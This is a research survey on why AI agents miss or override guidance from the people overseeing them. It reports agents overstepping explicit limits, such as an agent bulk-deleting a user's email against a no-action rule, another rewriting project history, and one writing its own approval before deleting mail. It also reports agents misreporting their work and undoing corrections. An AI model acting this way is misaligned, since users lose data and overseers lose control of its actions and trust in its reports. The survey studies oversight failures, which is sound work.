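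To succeed at the inserted task, a robot had to stop within 25 centimetres of a suitable viewpoint. It could easily accept the task and fail to find the target, so a failure doesn't mean that it resisted the new instruction. It may do better when it returns to the original task because it has explored more of the building by then. The benchmark also repeats the original instruction at that point, so it doesn't test whether the robot remembers its unfinished work.

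Extra training on choosing the right target, with more weight on the choices made when resuming, raised the two rates to 35.3% and 45.0%. The gap between them stayed about the same.

### How often developers correct coding agents

Real sessions contain far more corrections than these tests do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against finished work in 45.7%, together about half of all turns. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

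"Pushback" here covers corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work. A correction can also be a user supplying new information or changing their mind, so the agent wasn't necessarily wrong in half of its turns. A small Qwen model assigned the labels. In a check of 100 messages, it agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a narrower definition that excludes information the agent could not have had, which should produce a lower rate from the same logs.

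In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers said they had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said they had done so because it changed more than they had requested.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, some from an early release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which something had gone wrong and the user then pushed back. In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required, even after repeated complaints.

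The model that sorted the episodes attributed 36% to a failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received, and only 4% to context lost between turns. Forgetting therefore appears to be a minor cause, but this isn't certain, because a chat log doesn't record exactly what was in the agent's context after compaction, and "failure to follow" was the category for cases that fitted no other cause.

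Whether corrections hold is mostly unknown, because in 91% of the episodes the log didn't show whether the problem was ever solved. Of the 1,504 that were visibly solved, the agent solved 91% after the user pushed back and 3% on its own. Corrections evidently can work, but these figures don't give their success rate, because satisfied developers often move on without saying so.

Correcting an agent during a task worked in some sessions and failed in others. In *Wink* (2026), a second agent noticed that a coding agent was reviewing code by hand although the user had told it to use a particular review tool. After one correction, the coding agent ran the tool and finished the task. In a session from SWE-chat, an agent repeatedly changed the wrong setting of an animation despite the user's corrections.

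Problems also tend to recur. When one session contained an episode, the next session in the same project also contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. Failed corrections could explain this, but so could the fact that some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more.

### Replanning, undoing and keeping a correction in force

Even after a correction reaches the agent, the overseer still depends on the agent to change its plan, undo whatever no longer fits and keep following the correction. The web tasks show that agents often change their plans, at least when the new instruction gives them something specific to do.

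Undoing earlier work seems harder. In the failed map run, the agent had received the new starting point but left the old one in the form. Scale AI's *MultiChallenge update*, which reports on a test of long conversations, likewise finds that models have more trouble revising their own earlier answers than following instructions or recalling information.

An agent's own past actions can outweigh a direct instruction. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability of a repeat by +0.07, which is no detectable effect. Replacing the exact text of the failed call with a description of the failure changed it by −13.22, which makes a repeat about 550,000 times less likely. The models evidently copied the failed call from their context. An overseer of such a model would do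 better to have the scaffold replace the text of failed calls than to repeat the instruction. Larger models may behave differently.

*SecondChance* (2026) measured whether corrections last. Agents that had made an error got a plan for correcting it. On one benchmark, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error later undid the correction. On two others, 4 of 58 and 1 of 26 did. Ten of the 13 reversals came from open-weight models and followed actions the user hadn't requested. In a separate condition, the scaffold made the correction itself before handing control back to an open-weight model. The model still undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs, and 17 of those runs ended with it undone.

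None of these experiments tests a stop order. Stopping needs no new plan, so in one respect it should be easier than switching to a different route or product. But a stop order gives the agent no next action to replace the old one, and the agent has to keep following it while the rest of the context still describes an unfinished task. The results on small models that repeat failed calls suggest that agents could have real trouble with this.

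An agent that ignores a limit on what it may do can cause serious damage. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes in which the damage was hard to reverse. In most of them, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without the required confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work.

An agent's acknowledgement of an instruction isn't enough to reassure an overseer. Agents misreported their own work in 23% of all episodes. In more than a quarter of those cases, they had also broken an explicit instruction, typically while reporting that they had followed it. The developer could find this out only by checking the work.

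## The inbox deletion of February 2026

In February 2026, an AI agent bulk-deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, although she had told it not to act without permission. It kept deleting while she sent messages telling it to stop. The incident doesn't establish that the model ignored her, because the scaffold controls what stays in the context and when new messages enter it. Her instruction may have dropped out of the context before the deletions began, and her stop messages may have entered it too late.

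### What happened

The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people install on their own computers and can message through a chat app. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced Yue's posts about the incident on his blog. Yue had asked the agent to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox", according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

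In the real inbox, the agent started trashing old mail. A comment in one of its commands, labelled "Nuclear option", described trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Another described looping until everything old was gone. Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW". Unable to stop the agent by phone, Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed all the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

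Press accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman and Gizmodo report that it deleted the entire inbox, and Windows Central reports a "huge chunk". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the number of emails in the hundreds, and TechBriefly (2026) has 200 in its headline. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. The posts that Willison quotes give no number. "Entire" is probably an exaggeration, since the "Nuclear option" command was meant to spare recent mail and the keep list.

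### How a summary loses a condition

Yue's own diagnosis was that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. The posts don't include the summary, so this isn't proven, but it fits how OpenClaw worked. In its mid-February documentation, OpenClaw (2026) described compaction as summarising the older conversation near the context limit and keeping recent messages intact. In an inbox task, the condition could disappear as follows:

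1. The user sends one message containing a goal (find mail to delete) and a condition (wait for approval).
2. The agent reads the inbox page by page. Every page enters the context, and the user's message is soon among the oldest text there.
3. Near the limit, the scaffold has a model summarise the older text, including that message.
4. The model writes down what it needs to carry on, such as which mail it has checked and what comes next. "Suggest deletions and wait" can shrink to "delete old mail".
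5. The scaffold replaces the older text with the summary, which is now the agent's main statement of its task.
6. The next compaction summarises that summary, so the lost condition is unlikely to come back.

The toy inbox was presumably too small for the sequence to get past the second step. The weeks of good behaviour showed that the agent obeyed the instruction when it could see it, but they didn't show what the agent would do without the instruction.

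In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-staged the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an inbox of 460 emails, and OpenClaw's compaction prompt, which has a heading for constraints and preferences. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), they compacted it into a summary. They repeated this to get 20 summaries, then told the agent to continue from each one using five different phrases, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 sessions.

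The agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted mail in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of them (37%). It left the mail alone in the other 47, so losing the rule didn't make deletion inevitable. When the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted mail in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). These percentages are rough because they rest on only 20 summaries.

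Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summaries were the same as before, so in most sessions the restated rule followed a summary that had omitted it.

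### How often rules survive

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models from early 2026 on long programming tasks. The opening message contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

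On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Some of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may come from these differences between models, because only runs with many compactions count towards the later averages.

Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the researchers made compaction more or less frequent, so a developer who checks only whether the agent completes its work would not notice the loss.

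Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. Summaries lost 6.2% of the users' requirements about what to build, 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Yue's condition was the kind of instruction that summaries often lose. The researchers suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, but needs such constraints "only to continue correctly". An agent can also recover a lost feature request from the code it has already written, but the code usually won't show that the user wanted a folder left alone.

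Overall, the summaries in those sessions kept 81% of users' constraints, while Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for rules they inserted into long conversations. Most of their summarisers were smaller open models. Some of the conversations were stitched together from more than a hundred separate chats, so a model might reasonably treat an early rule as out of date. In one setting, retention reached about 90% when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long.

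*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how losing a rule affects behaviour. Chen gave seven models rules, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break one. No model broke a rule when the full context was available. After one compaction, models broke a rule in 30% of runs, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three AI judges checked 81 of the runs with compaction. Agents broke 40% of the rules that had been lost and none of those that had survived. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so rates in everyday use may be lower.

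The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. When Chen combined different models in these two roles, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs working from its own summaries and in 53% working from DeepSeek's, so its good record came from better summaries rather than greater obedience.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Pinning means the scaffold stores a rule separately and puts it back into the context word for word after each compaction. In Chen's experiments, this reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious either, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full context.

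Rules in the system message, the standing text that a scaffold sends with every request, were also safe if the scaffold didn't compact that message. In a test with three models, compaction didn't increase violations of rules placed there, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the user gave the same rules as standing instructions. Yue had given the condition in an ordinary message.

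Someone or something still has to recognise which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message and keep a separate list of rules, which the scaffold attached to the summary. The list kept 90–95% of the inserted rules. In the hardest setting, it kept 90.3%, while a summariser asked to preserve every rule kept at most 37.6%.

When the researchers asked a model to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant response, the list raised the share of compliant choices from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%. The list was least reliable for limits on actions, the kind Yue had set, and missed about 12% of them. The method as described also only adds rules, but a condition such as "until I tell you to" has to come off the list once the user gives permission, or the pinned copy will conflict with that permission.

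According to Tom's Hardware, Yue's agent later edited its own MEMORY.md file, whose contents effectively survive compaction. OpenClaw's later documentation describes an automatic reminder, before compaction, for the agent to save important notes to memory files. The reminder helps only if the model treats the condition as important, and by default the same model writes the summary that might omit it.

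### What happened to the stop messages

Compaction doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because they were new and OpenClaw's compaction kept recent messages. The scaffold first compared each incoming message with a fixed list of stop phrases. If the whole message matched one, the scaffold aborted the run without waiting for the model.

OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the list of stop phrases before and after it was expanded. Before, the only matches were "/stop" and the single words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", so none of Yue's messages matched.

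| Time | Yue's message | Would abort a run before the change | Would abort a run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | No | Not at first, but yes from release 2026.2.24-beta.1 |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The change was almost certainly a response to the incident. It doesn't mention Yue, but it added two of the messages almost word for word, and the notes for release 2026.2.24-beta.1 list a third (OpenClaw, 2026). If Yue's copy used the old list, sending just the word "stop" would have aborted the run, although the more explicit orders did not.

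A queue setting determined what happened to a message that didn't match. The default was "collect", according to a copy of the January 2026 documentation in openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw. This setting held new messages until the current run ended, then passed them to the model together. With this setting, the model would have received "Do not do that" only after it had finished deleting.

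By November, the default was "steer", according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. With this setting, the model receives a new message after its running tools have finished and before its next decision. That is much faster but doesn't interrupt a running command. If one command loops through the whole inbox, it can delete everything before the model reads the order to stop. A third setting, "interrupt", aborts the run whenever a new message arrives, but the user has to select it.

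The accounts of the incident don't give Yue's OpenClaw version or queue setting, so it's unclear whether the model saw the messages during the deletions. Under the default setting documented in January, the messages would have waited in the queue. There is stronger evidence that they didn't trigger an abort, because none was on the old list and the agent kept running commands.

### Four reasons an agent may seem to ignore guidance

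Yue couldn't have known from a phone whether the model had never received the guidance or had read it and carried on. There are at least four possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

| The guidance was ... | What happened | How to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | It had dropped out of the context before the agent acted | Read the exact context, including any summary | Pin it outside the summary |
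| Undelivered | The user sent it, but the scaffold hadn't passed it on | Compare when the user sent it with when it entered the context | Deliver messages sooner, and provide a stop control that doesn't depend on the model |
| Unnoticed | It was in the context, but the agent didn't take it into account | Restate it just before the action and see whether behaviour changes | Repeat it where it applies, or train the model to use it |
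| Overridden | The agent took it into account, but something else outweighed it | Look for reasoning that mentions it and then departs from it | Remove the conflicting text, or have the scaffold block the action until the user approves |

The model probably no longer had Yue's original instruction and probably never received the stop messages. Training it to obey instructions more reliably would not have fixed either problem, though a more cautious model might have asked before deleting anything. A scaffold that blocked deletions until Yue approved them would have prevented the damage, whatever the summary contained.

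According to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, screenshots show the agent later admitting that it had violated the instructions and apologising. This doesn't show that the instructions were in its context during the deletions, because Yue may have reminded it of them before it apologised.

Even if a summary omits the rule, compaction may not have caused the violation. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, the cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. The researchers suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to include that rule in its summary. To blame compaction, an investigator also has to show that the agent followed the rule until the summary omitted it.

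## How to measure uptake

Any measure of uptake has to include what the agent would have done without the help. Psychologists found a simple way to measure this in people long before anyone tried it on language models.

### How far people move towards advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person estimates a number, hears someone else's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

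weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Someone who first estimates 100, is advised 140 and settles on 112 has moved 12 of the 40 units, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the estimate didn't move, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted the advice completely.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and paid them for accuracy. Each student then saw another student's estimate, drawn at random, and could revise their own. On average, students gave the advice a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less weight than their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found that people discount advice this way, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

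If two people know about the same amount and make independent errors, averaging their estimates cancels part of the error, so a weight near 0.5 on the advice is usually best. In Yaniv's sample question, the student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1830. The average is 1867.5, close to the actual date of 1869.

The best weight of advice would have averaged 0.44 over the whole experiment, but the students lost very little accuracy by using less. Their average error dropped from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut it by only another 3–6%. A low weight of advice therefore doesn't show that someone has missed most of the benefit.

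Yaniv attributes the discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. This fits the finding that the better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the other half gave it 0.33.

The average weight can be misleading. In 58% of Yaniv's cases the weight was 0.3 or less, and in 22% it was 0.7 or more. An agent that copied three answers in ten and never looked at the rest would also average 0.3, without weighing any of them. The formula also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, so someone who moves from 100 to 103 after hearing 101 gets a weight of 3.

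### Advice from algorithms, and hints that students don't open

People often give the same advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph and then gave them all the same advice, "163 pounds", which was one pound off. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the number was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. Before averaging, the researchers set values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, which hides any cases where someone moved away from the advice.

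Other research had found an aversion to algorithms. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became less willing to choose an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But Logg and colleagues point out that participants who hadn't seen its mistakes chose the algorithm more often than a human forecast. In Logg and colleagues' own experiments, professional national security forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

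Researchers can't use the weight of advice to study people who never hear the advice, because the experimenter always delivers it. In research on tutoring software, that earlier failure is called help avoidance, when a student keeps making errors on a problem but doesn't open the program's hints. Some students do the reverse, called help abuse, and click through the hints until the program gives away the answer. Researchers can't identify either habit from clicks alone, because a student who can solve the step unaided is right to leave the hint closed. They also need an estimate of what the student can do alone, just as Cheng and colleagues needed one for a model before they could say it had neglected its calculator.

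### The same test on language models

*Human aversion?* (2025) comes closest to the original measure. It gave a language model predictions from two advisers, labelled as human, as machine or not at all, and calculated each adviser's weight from how close the model's final figure came to that adviser's prediction. The researchers also varied the order of the advisers, since a model may favour whichever comes first. These weights compare the advisers with each other, so they can't show whether the model gave both too little weight.

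Other studies give the model fixed answers to choose from, so they count how often it switches rather than measure how far it moves. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), four models answered a question and then received conflicting advice from a person and another language model. On two sets of yes-or-no questions, the models changed their answer about 7% of the time when the person was described as an expert and about 4% when described as a friend. When they switched after hearing from an expert, they chose the expert's answer in 91–95% of cases, and the expert label influenced them even when the expert was wrong.

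A switch rate needs a baseline, because a model may change its answer for no reason when asked again. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) includes one. In the experiment, a model chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice, presented as another model's answer, and was told that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was blanked out. In half of the runs, the researchers also blanked out the model's own first answer. The switch rate with both blanked out is the baseline, since any change of answer is then noise.

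Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of runs when it couldn't see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. When it could see its first answer and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer. This supports the suspicion that solvers in *Feedback Friction* repeated wrong options partly because each retry showed them their earlier answers.

Kumaran and colleagues could also compare the model with an ideal reasoner, because they read its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

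(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

If a model is about 80% confident in its answer, its confidence should rise to about 90% when the adviser agrees and fall to about 63% when the adviser disagrees. A larger reaction to opposing advice therefore isn't in itself a bias. To account for this, the researchers divided the actual change in confidence by the ideal change. They found that the models gave opposing advice far too much weight compared with supporting advice. The same model can thus be stubborn when it sees its own answer and oversensitive when someone contradicts it, and a single average of how much it listens would hide both problems.

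Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer something like a weight of advice for answers that aren't on a scale. They compare a model's preference between two answers before and after a tool or user proposes one of them:

log(final odds) = w · log(initial odds) + t,

where t is the push from the proposal and w is how much of its earlier preference the model keeps. An ideal reasoner has w = 1.

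In Kawada and Kellis's example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose the model was nine times as likely to answer 127 as 137 before it received the report. With w = 1, the report has to multiply the odds of 137 by more than nine to make 137 the more likely answer. With w = 0.4, the model's initial advantage for 127 shrinks to 9^0.4, so the report has to multiply the odds by only more than about 2.4. Kawada and Kellis measured values of w between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models doing arithmetic.

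The models kept more of their own preference when a user supplied the number than when a tool returned it. This may partly explain why the agents in Yang and colleagues' experiments adopted many false calculations from a tool but few from a user.

### Recovered share

An agent's task usually ends in success or failure, so researchers have a score where the judge-advisor experiment has an estimate. The recovered share is the part of the possible improvement that the agent achieves:

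recovered share = (score with help available − score without) / (ceiling − score without).

The ceiling is the score when the help is in the task description from the start, or when the agent has orders to use it. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues' test with details missing from the request, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the MCP-Atlas tasks without a user to ask, 78% with one, and 100% with the original requests. Its recovered share was

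(78 − 47) / (100 − 47) ≈ 58%.

For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the score was 44.5% without a planted solution, 55.9% with one in the folder, and 81.7% under orders to run it:

(55.9 − 44.5) / (81.7 − 44.5) ≈ 31%.

These two results don't show that agents use answers from people about twice as well as they use files. LHAW counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, while the Terminal-Bench scores are for single attempts, and the models and tasks also differ. The recovered share is most useful for comparing conditions within one experiment. For example, asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect when the file appeared raised its share from 31% to 42%.

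The choice of ceiling decides which failures count against the agent. Engländer and colleagues provide two candidates, and a perfect score is a third.

| Ceiling for gpt-oss-120b | Score | Recovered share | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution text in the task description | 76.3% | 36% | The agent should do as well as if the user had handed it the solution |
| Order to find and run the file | 81.7% | 31% | The agent should do as well as if it had been told to use the file |
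| Perfect score | 100% | 21% | Any agent that uses the solution will succeed |

The last assumption is clearly false here, since many runs failed even when the agent was told to use the script. Using a perfect score as the ceiling would count failures as neglect even when the script failed or the agent couldn't run it properly.

Opus's ceiling of 100% is probably too high, because it results from the way Pu and colleagues selected the tasks. If Opus solved 90% of the same tasks on a fresh attempt, its recovered share would be 72%. GPT-5.2's share on SWE-Bench Pro is above 100%, because the model scored 91% with a user and 88% on the original requests. Chance can easily account for those three points. The scores also come from different sets of tasks, since the 88% is based on 75 original tasks and the 91% on 100 shortened versions of them, which counts some tasks more than once. The higher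 score therefore doesn't mean that the user's answers were better than the full request.

One recovered share can also combine very different cases. Opus's overall 58% on MCP-Atlas, for example, describes neither the requests with one detail missing nor those with two. Pu and colleagues report scores for the two groups separately. Their percentages imply that Opus failed 15 of the 38 tasks with one missing detail when it had no user, and that having a user recovered 5 of them, a third. With two details missing, it failed 38 of 62, and having a user recovered 26, about two-thirds. Perhaps a request is more obviously incomplete when two details are missing.

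The share can be negative, as it was when gpt-oss-120b had to decrypt the planted solution. If the ceiling is barely above the score without help, the share is mostly noise, because dividing by such a small gap turns one task solved by luck into a large percentage.

### Changing only the help

A swap test can detect uptake even on a task that the agent would have solved without help, which a recovered share can't do. The test changes only what the help recommends and checks whether the agent's action changes to match. For example, researchers asked robots for tomato sauce instead of soup.

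For a software agent, a note in the project folder could ask for the report as a PDF in half of the runs and as a spreadsheet in the other half. The effect of the note is

P(PDF | note asks for PDF) − P(PDF | note asks for spreadsheet).

If the agent produces a PDF in 90% of runs whichever note it gets, the effect is zero. Someone who tested only the first note would report 90% compliance.

Both versions should be equally long, equally easy to carry out and in the same place, because otherwise the agent may be reacting to one of those differences. Each version also needs many runs. Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment was a swap test of the source that kept the number the same and changed only the label.

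Success rates alone can mislead a tester in a swap test. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) had three models find their way to a target with helpful directions, misleading directions or none. Two of them, Command A and GPT-4.1-mini, reached fewer targets with misleading directions, even when they had the full map, on maps where the wrong route split from the right one at the first step. On maps where the two routes began the same way, these models did better with misleading directions than with none. A tester who looked only at success on these maps could have concluded that the models had seen through the bad advice. The two groups of maps also differed in other ways, so the cause of the difference isn't settled.

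The third model, Gemini, raises a more basic problem. In most of its runs with the full map, its answer ended before it made a usable move, so a score of zero in those runs doesn't show whether it followed the directions.

### Why asking the model isn't enough

Counting how often the agent's written reasoning mentions the help would be much easier, but it can miss uptake. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasoning can be trusted by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that one option was correct, and comparing the model's answers with and without it. Models often switched to the hinted answer and gave reasons that didn't mention the hint. Chen's team found this even in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A tester who relied on the written reasoning would have recorded no uptake in these cases,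 although the hint had decided the answer.

GPT-6.1 Sol did much the same with the shortcuts in Rahman and colleagues' simulated home. The opposite error also occurs. The agent in the Venmo example wrote down the name of the "solution" command but never ran it, so counting mentions would have overstated its uptake.

A model's opinion of the help is also a poor guide to whether the model will use it. In separate trials, Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge whether a proposed answer was correct and to give their own answer after seeing the proposal. On logic puzzles, where every condition in a list has to hold, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. The researchers also altered some models' internal states so that the answer changed, and found that a model's stated verdict could then change to match. So at least some of these verdicts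 are written to fit the answer and play no part in producing it.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found a similar split between what models say about a source and what they do. The models said they trusted human experts more, but when they saw both track records and had to bet on either the expert or the algorithm, they mostly bet on the algorithm, even when its record was worse. The study covered eight models and six tasks, and the preference for the algorithm was statistically significant in 35 of the 48 model-task combinations.

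People's ratings of advice aren't a reliable measure of uptake either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or with another person. They rated the model as more convincing, but those who talked to it gave no more than those who talked to a person or received no advice.

### Good help and bad help

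An agent that follows all the help it reads gets a perfect recovered share if all the help is good. To distinguish good judgement from obedience, a test has to include bad help that looks as plausible as the good help. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent (invented numbers) | Follows good help | Follows bad help |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 100% | 100% |
| Selective | 80% | 10% |

Suppose that following good help always leads to success, following bad help always leads to failure, and either agent succeeds half the time when it ignores the help. If all the help is good, the obedient agent succeeds in 100% of runs and the selective one in 90%. If half the help is bad, the obedient agent succeeds in 50% and the selective one in 67.5%. The obedient agent does better only when more than about 82% of the help is good.

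So obedience works well in a folder that only trusted colleagues can edit, but badly on the open web. A tester who used only good help would wrongly rank the obedient agent first in every setting, while one who used only bad help would give a perfect score even to an agent that ignored all help.

Whether following help improves accuracy also depends on the agent's own ability. An agent that always follows help is as accurate as the help. If the help is right 70% of the time, an agent that scores 50% alone gains 20 points by always following it, and one that scores 90% alone loses 20. In their experiments, Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones. They recommend measuring four rates separately on the same questions: how often the model is right alone, how often it judges a proposed answer correctly, how often it adopts right proposals, and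 how often it adopts wrong ones.

People in Yaniv's experiments could tell good advice from bad, but only slightly. In one experiment, a computer generated advice, half of which pointed towards the truth and half away from it. People gave the helpful half an average weight of about 0.34 and the unhelpful half 0.28, and the advice barely improved their accuracy. The students in the first experiment gave advice a similar weight but reduced their error by a fifth because the advice was better, though they were probably no better at judging it.

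### An order of tests

Each of these measures covers only part of the way from help to action. The following sequence combines them to find the step at which an agent loses the help:

1. **Establish that the help matters.** Run the task without the help, then order the agent to use it. If the scores are the same, the agent either didn't need the help or couldn't use it, and there is no neglect to explain.
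2. **Check the context.** Record whether the help appears in the text the model actually received, including any summary. If it doesn't, the agent didn't look for it or the scaffold failed to deliver it.
3. **Point to the help without recommending it.** A message such as "There is a file called solution.sh" is enough. If use rises, the agent had probably not noticed the file. Some runs should get an equally long message with no information, like "Please carry on with the task", because any message from a user may change what an agent does.
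4. **Say what the help is for.** If use rises only now, the agent had noticed the help but hadn't judged it relevant.
5. **Swap the content.** Give some runs good help and others bad help, both in plain view. If the agent's plan or answer is the same either way, it gives the help no weight. If it follows both equally, it gives weight without judging quality.
6. **Compare the plan with the action.** If the agent states the right plan and does something else, have the scaffold start the planned command. If the agent then finishes the task, it had lost the help at the last step.

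Engländer and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench cover the early part of this sequence. The order to run the file was the first test, and the record of how often the file entered the context was the second. The request to reflect places part of the loss at noticing the file or judging it relevant. These two steps can't be separated, because the request didn't mention the file or its purpose, and no runs got a neutral message for comparison. The researchers also never planted a wrong solution by itself, so we don't know whether the agents that opened the file would have run a bad script just as readily.

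## Whether the same causes make agents disregard an overseer

Agents can miss an overseer's guidance for some of the same reasons they miss a useful file. A rule that the agent reads once in a project file and rarely needs is quite similar to the help that agents ignore, but a direct message about what to do next is much less similar.

### The cases side by side

The last column gives the best-supported cause so far, though in most rows the evidence falls well short of proof. In the bottom four rows, the help was guidance from an overseer.

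| Case | Channel | Did the agent request it? | Where the agent lost it | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted solutions | Information in the environment | No | Noticing it or judging it relevant | Attention fixed on the plan |
| Calculator and search in small models | Tools | It had to start the call | Judging the need or acting on it, depending on the measure | A weak link between needing a tool and calling it |
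| Critiques of wrong answers | Feedback | No | Giving it weight or acting on it | Attachment to an answer already in the context |
| False tool results | Tool output | Usually | Nowhere, as it gave them too much weight | Trust in plausible output |
| Robots with one task per scene | Standing instruction | No | Giving it weight | Redundancy in training |
| Requests with missing details | Answers from the user | Only if it asked | Getting the answer into the context | Asking too little or about the wrong thing |
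| Web tasks that changed midway | Messages during the task | No | Changing the action | Trouble revising earlier work |
| The inbox deletion | Standing instruction and stop messages | No | Keeping or getting them in the context | Compaction and the message queue |

### Testing each cause against the cases

Lost context has the strongest causal evidence, but it applies to few of the cases. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary that omitted a rule, the model broke the rule in 60% of runs. It never did so when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that, in four areas of work where violations were common, agents overstepped their limits in 87% of runs after a summary that left the limits out, and never after one that kept them. Lost context fits the inbox deletion well, but it can't explain the planted files, the uncalled tools or the robots, because in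 those cases the model still had the information.

The explanation that agents fix their attention on their plan fits more of the cases. The agents that passed over a solution file, ordered everything in a shopping cart or failed to mention a spreading puddle all carried on with what they had set out to do. But this explanation is also the vaguest, and three attempts to train the habit away failed. It also fits the web tasks less well, because a message that corrected the request raised Claude Opus 4.5's success from 2% to 54%, so a direct message from the user can evidently interrupt a plan.

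Redundancy in training has the clearest mechanism. If a signal never changes the right action during training, the model gets no reward for learning to use it. This predicts which robots obey a swapped instruction, and it could explain why software agents overlook unexpected files and rules that seldom apply. Nobody has tested it directly on language-model agents. It also doesn't explain repeated wrong answers on multiple-choice questions well, since being told that option B is wrong changes what the right answer could be.

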